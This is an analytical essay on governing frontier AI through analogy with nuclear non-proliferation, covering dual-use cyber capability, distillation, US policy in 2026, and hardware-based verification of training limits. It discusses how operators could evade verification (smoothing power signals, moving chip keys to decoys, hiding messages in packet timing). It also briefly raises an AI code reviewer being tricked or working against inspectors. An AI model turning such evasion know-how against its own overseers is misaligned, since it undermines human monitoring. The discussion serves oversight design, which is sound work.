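Defenders must find a flaw before they can repair it, and they often have to show that an intruder could use it before anyone will pay for the repair. Companies hire people to break into their networks for this reason. Attackers do the same work without permission, then exploit the flaw instead of reporting it. A model trained to be good at finding and demonstrating flaws for defenders will therefore be good at most of an attacker's work.

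Whether attackers or defenders gain more from a model depends largely on who gets it first and how fast they can act. A software company can search its own code for flaws before releasing it, and one repair can protect millions of customers. But customers have to install the repair, and an attacker needs only one machine that doesn't have it. Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start by offering Mythos for defensive work before a wider release.

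Companies also try to separate legitimate from harmful uses by considering who the user is. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from people the company has flagged as high-risk. This is sensible, but it depends on knowing what a customer intends. American export officials had said this was hard to establish when they restricted chips in 2022. The approach also works only while the company controls access. The AI Security Institute found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, had lagged the best closed ones on cyber skills by 6 to 10 months in 2025 and that the gap had since narrowed. Those findings predate the largest recent jumps in capability, so the lag may have grown again. Either way, such safeguards delay misuse, and defenders have to use that time to prepare.

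### Copying by asking questions

A competitor can also learn from a closed model without stealing it. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers and trains another model to imitate them. Companies routinely do this to make cheaper versions of their own products. On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). American officials had already licensed chip sales to Alibaba.

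Distillation is not in itself illegal, but using it to build a competitor breaks OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms. Chinese officials have defended it as a standard technique. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026) quoted an unnamed American official who said Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had caught up. People familiar with the Chinese companies called it one cause among several, which seems likelier, because a company also needs chips and able engineers to make use of another model's answers. Still, distillation makes it hard to control models the way reactors are controlled, because each question looks like ordinary use by a paying customer, and selling answers is the American companies' business.

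### The White House Accord and the bills in Congress

On 29 September 2026 AI companies signed voluntary commitments with Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will have to choose their auditors before they know the standards. An auditor hired by a company is also less independent than an IAEA inspector. Anthropic is taking part although the Pentagon still excludes its products.

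Three proposals in Congress would go further, but none had become law by early December. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that all three provide for a regulator in the Commerce Department, government evaluations, and a power to block dangerous models. They would leave stronger state laws in place. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers of advanced models to get approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. It would also allow limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its provisions would not take effect for 18 months.

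The Commerce Department also promotes American business, so the choice of it recalls the IAEA's two jobs of promoting and policing nuclear energy. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but a bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. In November he told foreign leaders that he opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

### Who gains from treating models as a security matter

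People who think this attention is overdue can point to the cyber results. Between April and December 2026, the best models progressed from a weakly defended practice network to a hardened one. The main barriers to misuse were safeguards the sellers had designed, although governments do not usually leave such decisions to sellers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training.

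David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called that plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The suspicion is reasonable, because a large company can spread the cost of audits and evaluations over far more revenue than a small one, and a campaign against distillation protects American companies' sales as well as national security. But the charge fits some proposals better than others. Established companies have little to gain from liability for their models' unintended actions, or from an official who can delay their next release. They would gain much more from rules that a developer could meet only by keeping its weights secret, because their cheapest competitors publish their weights.

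Other critics fear an arms race. Officials who see a model as a weapon will find it hard to accept a delay that a rival might not match. Reuters reported that Trump said in November he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Hickey adds that governments unable to tell civilian from military models may misjudge one another's intentions, as Soviet officials did with American biological research. The danger is real, but companies were racing before governments took much interest, and ignoring the cyber results would not end that race.

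In the name of security, governments can restrict a dangerous capability or make sure that their own armed forces get it without conditions. In 2026 the American government used its legal powers over AI models mainly to seek unconditional military access, against a company that wanted to keep two limits. It left the restriction of dangerous capabilities largely to voluntary promises.

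## Whether limits on AI could be verified

Vaynman and Volpe doubt that governments could verify each other's compliance with an agreement to limit AI, and they call the challenges "insurmountable". A military AI system would look like a civilian one unless inspectors could study its code. But armed forces and companies are building the same methods into much of what they do, so inspectors with that access might also learn about weapons and products that the agreement did not cover.

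Their alternative is to limit behaviour, as with anti-satellite tests. Two governments might agree not to use AI to attack each other's power grids, for example, and monitor the grids rather than the models. Responding only after the harm may be tolerable if an attack cuts off power for a day and the victim can identify the attacker. It is much less attractive for a model that helps somebody make a pathogen, because the first violation could be catastrophic.

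### Chips as the counterpart of fissile material

Supporters of verification reply that inspectors could count hardware instead of interpreting software. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons. Large training runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect, governments can withhold the chips, and the number of operations is a rough measure of what a model can do. Nuclear inspectors similarly weigh fissile material such as uranium because they cannot measure intentions.

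In 2023, Baker compared verifying limits on AI with verifying nuclear arms control and was cautiously hopeful. Baker expected the foreseeable difficulties to be no worse than those governments had already managed in nuclear arms control, if engineers and governments prepared for them. Engineers would need a secure and affordable way to check chips without exposing the data on them, and governments would need to set up a limited inspection system that they could strengthen later, as they did with the IAEA's. Baker noted that the United States and the Soviet Union had told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Under a later treaty, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile through a soft cover that hid their design.

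This reply answers a narrower question than Vaynman and Volpe asked. Limits on huge training runs would not affect a target-recognition program for a drone, which a developer can train on a few chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) concede in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses. The pessimistic view largely stands if the aim is to keep AI out of weapons, but counting chips is more promising for limiting the most capable general models.

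A verifier of limits on AI has to establish what declared chips have been computing, as well as keep track of them and look for undeclared ones. Making a bomb from declared plutonium requires removing it from storage, so the next inventory will come up short. A declared chip can run a forbidden program without leaving its rack, so an inventory would not reveal the misuse.

### The size of a forbidden training run

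In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for controlling AI through its hardware. Four set a ceiling on training, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference. One of these ceilings is 10²⁵, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk.

The number of chips needed to reach a ceiling is

chips = operations ÷ (speed of one chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds).

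Nvidia's H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Suppose the developer achieves 40 per cent of that, a plausible figure for a large run, and trains for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Then a run of 10²⁵ operations takes

10²⁵ ÷ (9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 2,900 chips.

A patient developer could instead use 800 chips for a year. The table shows the same calculation for the other ceilings, using Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of about one kilowatt per chip.

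| Ceiling (operations) | Chips for a 100-day run | Power | Time on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.3 MW | 3 days |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 3 MW | 29 days |
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 290 MW | 8 years |

These figures shrink as developers learn to get the same capability from less computing. If the computing needed halves every year, a model that takes 2,900 chips today will take about 360 in three years. If it falls to a third every year, the same model will take about 110. Chips are improving too. If the computing they do per watt grew by 60 per cent a year, this and yearly halving would together reduce a 3-megawatt run to about 90 kilowatts in three years. All three rates are assumptions chosen for illustration. Developers can also get under a ceiling by distilling a small model from a large one.

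A kilogram of plutonium will be as useful in a bomb in ten years as it is now. Better designs need less plutonium, but physics limits the reduction, and the IAEA has been able to keep the same significant quantities for decades. An AI agreement with a fixed ceiling would gradually stop covering the capabilities it was meant to control, while lowering the ceiling would bring in more and more harmless users.

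The most capable models, however, have required more and more computing. Ansari cites an estimate that the computing used to train them has doubled about every six months. Governments that wanted to monitor only the most capable models could therefore keep looking for very large sites, as long as they accepted that the capabilities of earlier models would spread.

### Finding undeclared data centres

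Koopmanschap and Barten expect finding hidden chips to become unmanageable first. The eight proposals contain 15 kinds of measure for controlling known chips but only eight for finding hidden ones, and two of the proposals have no measures for finding hidden chips.

A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In one test on satellite images, a program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit of 10,000 chips rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

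The 2,900 chips in the example fall below that limit even before any gain in efficiency. A ceiling of 10²⁷ operations would be much easier to police, because 290,000 chips are hard to hide and a secret site with 10,000 would need eight years to reach it.

Sales records help limit how many chips could be hidden. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would reduce the number unaccounted for to about a million. If those are as fast as an H100, they could carry out more than 300 runs of 10²⁵ operations at once. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a site with as many as 100,000 chips if its owner is actively concealing it.

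The other main source of evidence is people who know about a covert project. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most effective ways to find such projects. The American securities regulator pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than two billion dollars since 2010. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for the informant's family. Baker and colleagues are less sure how well this would work, since it depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Few people may know about a site with 3,000 chips, because it does not need a large staff.

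The nuclear record is not encouraging either. Baker notes that in 2021, even among the 132 states that had accepted its stronger inspection rules, the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 had undeclared material or activities. Nuclear inspectors can at least find traces of uranium in a building after its owner has emptied it. Baker found no obvious equivalent for AI, and an operator who deletes a training run and removes the chips may leave no physical trace.

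### Keeping track of new chips

AI verification has an advantage over nuclear safeguards because far fewer companies can make advanced chips than can mine uranium. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory used with them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten propose following each chip from the factory to a monitored data centre and halting production at any factory that inspectors cannot track. Inspectors would learn how many chips each customer was buying, which is commercially sensitive but reveals nothing about anyone's model.

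A chip register started now would miss chips already smuggled. It would also need the cooperation of every government with an advanced chip industry. Koopmanschap and Barten are confident that the world could stop production, but only as a matter of engineering, because they deliberately leave out law, commerce and sovereignty. China is investing heavily to end its dependence on foreign chip factories, and if it succeeds, tracking would be much harder unless China joined the register.

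Inspectors could check where a registered chip is by timing its replies. A trusted server sends the chip a mathematical challenge that can be answered only with that chip's secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond means the key is no more than 150 kilometres from the server. An owner can make a chip seem further away by delaying its reply, but not closer. However, somebody who extracted the key could defeat the check by putting it in a decoy near the server and moving the chip elsewhere. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than a million dollars over several years.

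### What declared chips have computed

Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, but they will not see what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that more access can often make up for technology that is not ready. That is true for detection, but more access also increases the risk of disclosure that worried Vaynman and Volpe. Researchers have therefore looked for methods in which a machine examines the evidence and the inspector learns only the result.

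One way to check a developer's training record is to rerun parts of the training. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals and gives inspectors a "hash" of each one, a short fingerprint that changes if the copy is altered but does not reveal its contents. The inspectors later choose some intervals at random, and the developer repeats those parts of the training in a small computing centre that both sides trust. If the results match the fingerprints, the record is probably genuine. But the same program can produce slightly different numbers each time it runs, so the check must allow small differences, which a dishonest developer could exploit. The check also cannot rule out that the chips were used for other, undeclared work.

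Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose monitoring a data centre's traffic with devices on every cable between it and the outside world. Each device hashes all the traffic. The inspectors receive only the hashes, and an optical splitter lets the operator confirm that nothing else reaches them. The operator keeps the original data and must produce any part the inspectors ask to check in a secure facility. If one record in a thousand is false, a random check of 3,200 will find at least one of them 96 per cent of the time, however many records there are. The devices also replace some technical details of each data packet with random values and change its timing, because the operator could otherwise use these to hide messages.

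Nobody has built this device, though Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could make a demonstration version in a few months. It would make it hard to get the results of a forbidden training run out of the building, but would not stop the run itself. Even then, it would work only if inspectors could be sure there was no other cable or transmitter.

Electricity use can provide evidence of training while revealing much less about the model. Training repeats the same step, so a data centre's power rises and falls at a regular rate, 0.9 times a second in one illustration from *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). In that paper's model of power use, answering users' questions produces no such rhythm. But if the power equipment smooths out fluctuations near that rate, the training signal disappears and the rest of the pattern looks normal. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from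 GPU Supply Current* (2026) recorded the current that a real H200 GPU drew during training, question-answering and unrelated work, including training hidden inside work declared as question-answering. This is the right kind of test, but a treaty would need the method to work across thousands of chips whose owner was trying to defeat it.

Ansari reports that programs that classify workloads have recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy when the operator co-operated, but found no systematic tests against deliberate evasion. Even at that accuracy, false accusations could be a problem. If a program wrongly flagged 5 per cent of innocent sites, checking 1,000 such sites would produce 50 false accusations.

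Large computing sites raise the same difficulty as large reprocessing plants. If inspectors can estimate the computing done at a site with 100,000 chips to within 3 per cent, the uncertainty equals the work of 3,000 chips, enough for the 10²⁵ run in the example. Baker and colleagues accept that small violations could fall within the sensors' margins of error, which is one reason they confine their methods to activities that use thousands of chips for months.

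The most direct evidence would come from the chips. Nvidia's H100 chip already counts its operations, but the company designed the counters for debugging, and an owner could tamper with them. One proposal would spread 10,000 small security circuits across each chip, using less than 1 per cent of its transistors. Each circuit would stop working unless an authority kept renewing its licence. The Chinese government would have to trust circuits from an American designer and accept that a foreign body could switch off its data centres. Ansari argues that such hardware can be breakable as long as tampering leaves evidence. A government could probably break the security on a few chips in a laboratory, but not on thousands one at a time. The greater danger is that somebody builds a flaw into every chip at the factory.

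If all these methods leave doubt, Koopmanschap and Barten would have inspectors cut the power to the site, which is why they consider the control of declared chips solvable. Their argument is technically sound, but governments want to use their data centres, and few would sign an agreement that might let inspectors shut them down whenever the sensors were inconclusive.

### Research that needs only a few chips

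A limit on training would not stop researchers from finding ways to do more with less computing, so some proposals would restrict the research too. Scher lists 28 measures for this: eight against covert projects, twelve for declared organisations, five for monitored chips, and three to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading. They range from sting operations to auditors based inside AI companies, like the resident inspectors that American regulators have kept at every nuclear power plant since 1978.

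Limits on AI research would be hard to verify because the research requires so little equipment. According to a study Scher cites, about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

Two things make the task less hopeless. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret research group would eventually want a big cluster. If inspectors reviewed all the training code on monitored clusters, they might notice an undeclared method. Also, probably only tens of thousands of people are able to advance the frontier. Scher guesses that criminalising the research would cut it to 1 to 10 per cent of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative.

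Both advantages weaken as AI systems take over the research. A covert project would then need chips but hardly any scientists, so it would have few potential whistleblowers. Inspectors could also use AI to review a company's code and report only violations, which would protect trade secrets. But they would have to be sure that nobody could trick the reviewing system and that it was not working against them. Scher also warns that governments could use this kind of monitoring for political repression.

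### What exists and what is only proposed

The table combines Ansari's ratings of 20 mechanisms with the later work.

| Mechanism | State of development | What the inspector learns |
|---|---|---|
| Site visits | Ready; long used in nuclear plants | Location, layout and number of chips |
| Satellite images | In use | Location and approximate size |
| Whistleblowers, intelligence | In use | Whatever the source knows |
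| Chip register | Feasible soon | Who owns which chips |
| Location by reply time | Feasible soon, in software | Approximate position |
| Recognising training from power use | Works with co-operative operators; laboratory tests on a single chip | The type of work |
| Network devices | Design only | Hashes and the result of each check |
| Rerunning training records | Protocols still incomplete | Whether the record is genuine |
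| Tamper-resistant meters and off-switches on chips | Proposed, no working prototype | Total operations |
| Joint approval of training runs by several governments | Speculative | That a run is planned |

Since Baker's comparison in 2023, researchers have made more progress on the first of the two preparations than governments have on the second. Baker focused mainly on mechanisms built into new chips, but companies have since bought millions of chips without them. In 2025, Baker and colleagues described six approaches, of which only one depends on the chip itself. Two use separate devices that engineers could attach to existing hardware, and three rely on people. They think each approach could eventually provide meaningful evidence on its own, but that it will probably be possible to evade the technical ones until much more research is done.

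Training has also become easier to spread across many sites. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents, connected by the ordinary internet. In one project, the computers exchanged results only once every 38 minutes. These models are far smaller than frontier models, but the method weakens the assumption that a large training run must happen in one big building.

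Governments have not set up the limited inspection system that Baker recommended. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain all relied on companies' own figures for training and had no independent technical way to check them.

Delay matters more for AI than it did for plutonium. Ansari cites an estimate that meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If the computing needed for a given capability halved every year, the 2,900-chip run would need only 11 to 65 of today's chips by the time the meters were common. Inspections, rewards for whistleblowers and a chip register could begin much sooner, when such a run would still take thousands of chips.

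## Which nuclear lessons apply to AI

American officials often compare AI with nuclear weapons to argue for developing AI faster. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to win the race to advanced AI. In February 2025 Chris Wright, the energy secretary, called that race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026) cites both in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* and thinks the comparison is misdirecting policy.

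Others use the same comparison to argue for restraint. In September 2026 Ivonne A-Baki, a candidate for UN secretary-general, said that governments should regulate AI like nuclear weapons and that the United States and China had to agree on AI's future, according to Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026). Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argued in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* that the world had governed dangers such as nuclear weapons and must now do the same for AI. Rinaldi (2026) objected in *Cosa possono insegnarci le armi nucleari sulla regolamentazione dell'IA* that non-proliferation never removed the prospect of nuclear war.

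### What researchers have taken from nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and sorts them by the problem each work addresses.

| Problem | Nuclear precedents | Ideas for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early development of a powerful technology | Fission research before 1945, the plans for international control | Early safety research, international control |
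| International security | Arms races, deterrence, Atoms for Peace | Deterrence between AI powers, limits on chip exports |
| Institutions and agreements | The IAEA, the NPT, arms control treaties | An international inspectorate, limits on military AI |
| Safety at home | Reactor licensing, accident reports, liability law | Proof of safety from developers, compulsory incident reports |

Hatz's main finding is that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. Researchers borrow concepts such as deterrence, look for mistakes to avoid, and cite the bold 1946 plan to get their own bold plans considered. Few of the works propose simply copying a nuclear institution. It is also useful to know why a policy that worked for uranium would fail for AI.

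The review probably makes the comparison look more useful than it is, because Hatz included only works that drew on nuclear history in some depth and made recommendations. A researcher who thought the comparison worthless would be unlikely to write such a work. But Hatz's argument about how people use the comparison does not depend on the sample.

Relying on secrecy is one mistake to avoid. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work Hatz reviews, points out that Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security. He concludes that AI developers cannot leave safety research until just before they build a very powerful system and count on a secret lead to give them time. Zaidi and Dafoe show that American officials and the public badly misjudged their lead. Many Americans believed in a single "atomic secret", although scientists kept explaining that the basic science was public and that industrial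 resources mattered more. In August 1945 the government published a semi-technical account of the bomb project with the support of General Groves, who thought it would be of little use to the Soviet Union. The Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies. The warning applies well to AI because competitors can learn from a closed model by asking it questions.

Concepts borrowed from nuclear strategy need more care. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues have adapted the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each government's ability to attack its rivals' AI infrastructure deters them from seeking dominance through AI. Israel's raid on Osirak is a discouraging precedent, because it drove Iraq's programme into hiding. In the late 1940s several American generals wanted to attack the Soviet bomb programme, but according to Zaidi and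 Dafoe, the United States had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947 and too little intelligence to choose targets. Threats to sabotage AI would also depend on identifying targets, so they would work best against huge data centres, which are also the easiest to monitor under a treaty.

### An "IAEA for AI"

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate that the IAEA's creation was a precedent for regulating AI, according to Röhrlich's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has proposed an equivalent agency for AI. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) still recommends the IAEA's mixture of inspection and technical help as a model. But *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, lists seven kinds of international body that people have proposed, including scientific panels and joint laboratories.

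Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, tested the idea of such an agency against cases in which governments broke the rules. The IAEA could inspect Iran and report what it found, but it depended on the Security Council for sanctions. Similarly, after the inspectorate for chemical weapons found Syria in violation, its members suspended Syria's privileges in 2021, but Russia's support for Syria in the Security Council blocked stronger measures.

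This weakness would be worse for AI. The NPT mainly restrained countries that had no veto in the Security Council, and the five with vetoes kept their nuclear weapons. An AI agreement would have to restrain the United States and China above all, and both have vetoes. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) recommends rules that stop powerful members from shielding themselves, but those members would have to agree to them first.

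Wasil answers that even a temporary agreement would be worth having if it gave researchers ten or thirty years to learn how to build advanced AI safely, and that honest inspection reports are valuable even without enforcement. This standard is fair, and the nuclear agreements also look better when judged by it. But governments would have to create the agency quickly, and Ansari notes that the nuclear system took decades to build. The Additional Protocol came 51 years after the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

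Another objection, made in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), is that AI capabilities have no equivalent of the nuclear material that safeguards inspectors measure, so an AI agency might copy the IAEA's form without the knowledge that makes it work. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, called such an agency unlikely because the spread of AI is so hard to control, according to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026). An agency that tracked chips would partly answer both objections, though it would still have to find out what the chips were computing.

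### Chips for Peace

Cullen O'Keefe's 2024 proposal, "Chips for Peace", draws on Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. Member countries would regulate frontier models at home, share the benefits of AI widely, and together withhold chips and other essential inputs from countries that did not join.

Eisenhower's officials could offer fuel that was far from bomb-grade. Advanced AI chips can't be limited to peaceful uses in the same way, because the chips that run a hospital's model can also help train a forbidden one. Hatz and a co-author make a similar objection in a series of essays on Atoms for Peace, arguing that AI has no obvious "weapons-grade" version that countries could give up in exchange for access to the rest. They add that competition makes it hard for the leading countries to promise restraint convincingly, and that withholding chips could deepen divisions and even provoke an arms race.

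The members could avoid part of this problem by offering access to models over the internet instead of sending chips. They would keep the hardware and could cut off a customer who broke the terms, much as the United States leased reactor fuel in the 1950s and took it back after use. This kind of dependence helped to restrain Taiwan, but it also gave Iran and Brazil a reason to want their own plants, and France and West Germany were willing to sell what the United States would not. A government that dislikes the terms of Chips for Peace can already download an open-weight model. The bargain is therefore attractive only while the members' models are clearly better than the free ones, and the members will find it harder to ask for anything in return as that gap narrows.

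### International ownership again

Some proposals revive the 1946 plan's idea of international control. Emery-Xu and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that new technologies may demand something equally ambitious. Ian Hogarth, who chaired Britain's AI Safety Institute, has proposed an "island", a secure joint laboratory that would do all research on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Other governments and companies would have to stay out of the field.

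The attraction is the same as it was for the American consultants, because any large training run elsewhere would itself be a violation. But a forbidden training run is harder to recognise than a uranium mine, so the laboratory's owners would have to control nearly all large data centres or rely on verification methods that engineers have not finished developing. They would also be taking over an industry that is already a major part of the economy, whereas no nuclear power industry existed in 1946.

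Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better policymaking could have saved the 1946 plan. They suggest it might have survived under very different circumstances, such as military parity between the two powers, fewer conflicts over Europe and Asia, or leaders who worried much more about the arms race. AI looks more promising on parity, because China and the United States both have capable AI companies and could give up similar things at the same time.

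In other respects AI looks harder to limit. Hiroshima showed everyone what the bomb could do, but nothing comparable has demonstrated the dangers of AI. Zaidi and Dafoe also point out that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country is sure it could retaliate after an attack, but nobody can see a similar plateau for AI. A government that expects every improvement to bring an advantage has more reason to reject a limit.

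The most practical lesson is that anyone who wants international control of AI would do well to have a detailed plan ready before a crisis, because interest may not last long enough to write one. Officials took radical plans for international control of atomic energy seriously for a few years because the bomb was so spectacular and a terrible war had made ordinary politics look inadequate. Much of the support was shallow. Baruch and his team wanted an agreement only if the United States had to compromise little, and the enthusiasm of James Byrnes, the secretary of state, depended on how flexible he thought the Soviets were. Even the scientists who most wanted international control spent more of their energy in 1946 on a domestic fight over civilian control of atomic energy.

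### Triggers instead of weapons-grade material

Hatz and her co-author suggest "if-then commitments" to supply the missing threshold. Developers could continue their work unless a test showed that a model had reached a dangerous capability that everyone had agreed on beforehand. They would then have to take the precautions they had promised, or stop.

A test of what a model can do remains meaningful as developers become more efficient, unlike a fixed ceiling on the computing used in training. The British cyber tests show that a threshold based on such a test can be clear, because they check whether a model gets through a hardened network without help.

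A laboratory that measures uranium enriched to 4 per cent can rule out 90 per cent, but a failed test cannot rule out a capability in an AI model, which may pass a month later with better instructions or software tools. Testers would therefore have to set the trigger well below the capability they feared and repeat the tests after release.

Who decides on the response also matters. When OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its first "Critical" cyber rating, the company had written the definition, judged that the model met it, and chosen the safeguards. An agreement between governments would have to settle in advance who does each of these. Even then, a clear threshold does not guarantee a response. Inspectors reported when Iran enriched uranium beyond 3.67 per cent, but governments still disagreed about what to do.

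### The case against the comparison

Many critics would reject all these proposals because they think nuclear technology and AI are too different. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) made this argument soon after Altman's testimony, and AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) makes it in more detail.

AI has a wider range of uses than nuclear technology. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the most important political use of nuclear technology is the bomb. AI is a general-purpose technology that will mostly serve commerce, and even armies will often use it for office work and logistics. A system designed to keep a weapon rare is therefore poorly suited to a technology that almost every business wants.

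The article also argues that non-proliferation works like an export cartel, which needs an input that outsiders cannot get elsewhere. Plutonium and enriched uranium meet that condition. Chips come closest for AI, but people smuggle them, Chinese companies may learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the number needed. A trained model is software, so people can copy it indefinitely, and companies have commercial reasons to spread it.

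Finally, even a crude nuclear weapon changes a country's position immediately, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance, so there is no obvious threshold for "getting" AI that others must stop a country from crossing. The article recommends working through bodies like those that set standards for aviation, telecommunications and medicines, and warns that pursuing an "IAEA for AI" would take time away from them.

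Other critics stress that private companies build and control AI, whereas governments owned the early nuclear plants. Gibbons quotes two experts who say that nuclear weapons have no counterpart to "the public release of a generally usable, improvable, and potentially transformative capability". She does find a useful parallel between an American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone, and the heads of a few companies, who can decide almost alone to release a model that might harm millions. Experts also disagree about how dangerous AI is, which makes a treaty hard to negotiate.

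### Who drew the nuclear line

Röhrlich, who has written a history of the IAEA, replies that the line between peaceful and dangerous nuclear activities was never as clear as the critics assume. Diplomats, lawyers and engineers negotiated it, and most nuclear crises have been arguments about where it lay. In 1955 American planners saw reprocessing as a normal part of a future industry. Twenty years later the United States treated a Korean reprocessing plant as a step towards a bomb, although the chemistry had not changed. She also notes that governments adopted the controls they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones.

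Her argument shows that the lack of an agreed threshold for AI is no reason to give up on one. But nuclear negotiators were setting thresholds for things physicists could already measure, such as the percentage of uranium-235 or the kilograms of material. AI negotiators would also have to agree on what to measure. The British tests offer a way to start measuring the danger from hacking, but other dangers may be much harder to test safely.

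Some of the other differences are smaller than they look. A finished bomb may change a country's position overnight, but most nuclear controls deal with latency, which is a matter of degree. The AI Frontiers article says that export controls on AI only give the exporter limited time. Nuclear controls often did no more, as when American officials tried to delay Pakistan's purchases of centrifuge parts. In 2025 the article also called it uncertain whether AI's help to would-be weapon makers was a real or hypothetical danger. The 2026 tests have largely removed that doubt, at least for cyber attacks.

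The argument about general use is much harder to answer. It rules out treating AI as a whole like plutonium, and standards bodies are the sensible choice for ordinary products. But they would do little about a government that secretly trained a model for cyber attacks. Airlines follow common safety rules because they want foreign airports to accept their aircraft, and a government running a secret weapons programme has no such reason to comply.

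### Lessons that survive the differences

Suppliers should set conditions before a technology spreads. Canada sold India a reactor on weak terms, and the United States later found that it could not impose stricter ones on India or the European Community. How this lesson applies to AI depends on what a company provides. A customer who uses a model over the internet must accept new terms or lose access. A customer who buys chips keeps them but may want the next generation, which leaves the supplier some leverage. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights needs nothing more from the developer, whereas a reactor's owner may still need fuel. Developers must therefore settle any important conditions before they release the weights, a stricter requirement than reactor suppliers faced.

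The case for having separate agencies promote and inspect a technology is mixed. Law and Ho (2023), in *Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance*, ask what AI can learn from the IAEA, which does both. The agency missed Iraq's secret plants because it lacked access and information, and there is little sign that its promotion of nuclear power was to blame. Its technical help also gave poorer countries a reason to join. An international AI agency might need to offer something similar.

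The case for separating regulation from promotion is stronger at home, because a domestic regulator does not have to persuade companies to join. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 and gave reactor licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Altman has suggested an equivalent for AI, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). Several works in Hatz's review also propose borrowing the rule that operators must show a plant is safe, rather than officials having to prove it is dangerous. These lessons apply even if AI does not resemble a bomb, but they require a regulator with its own experts. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that industry could capture an AI institution. The danger is greater if the department that regulates AI is also responsible for selling American technology abroad.

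Buyers resent suppliers who change the terms after a sale. Nuclear suppliers in the 1970s often had good reason to do so, because the original terms had been careless, but their customers still concluded that they needed their own plants. Chinese officials concluded much the same about chips. A supplier of a technology that improves every few months cannot promise never to change the rules, but it can state at the time of sale which test result or misuse would end further deliveries, as the if-then commitments would. Customers would then know what they were accepting, though they would still object if the supplier enforced the rule against some and excused others, as the United States did in the 1970s.
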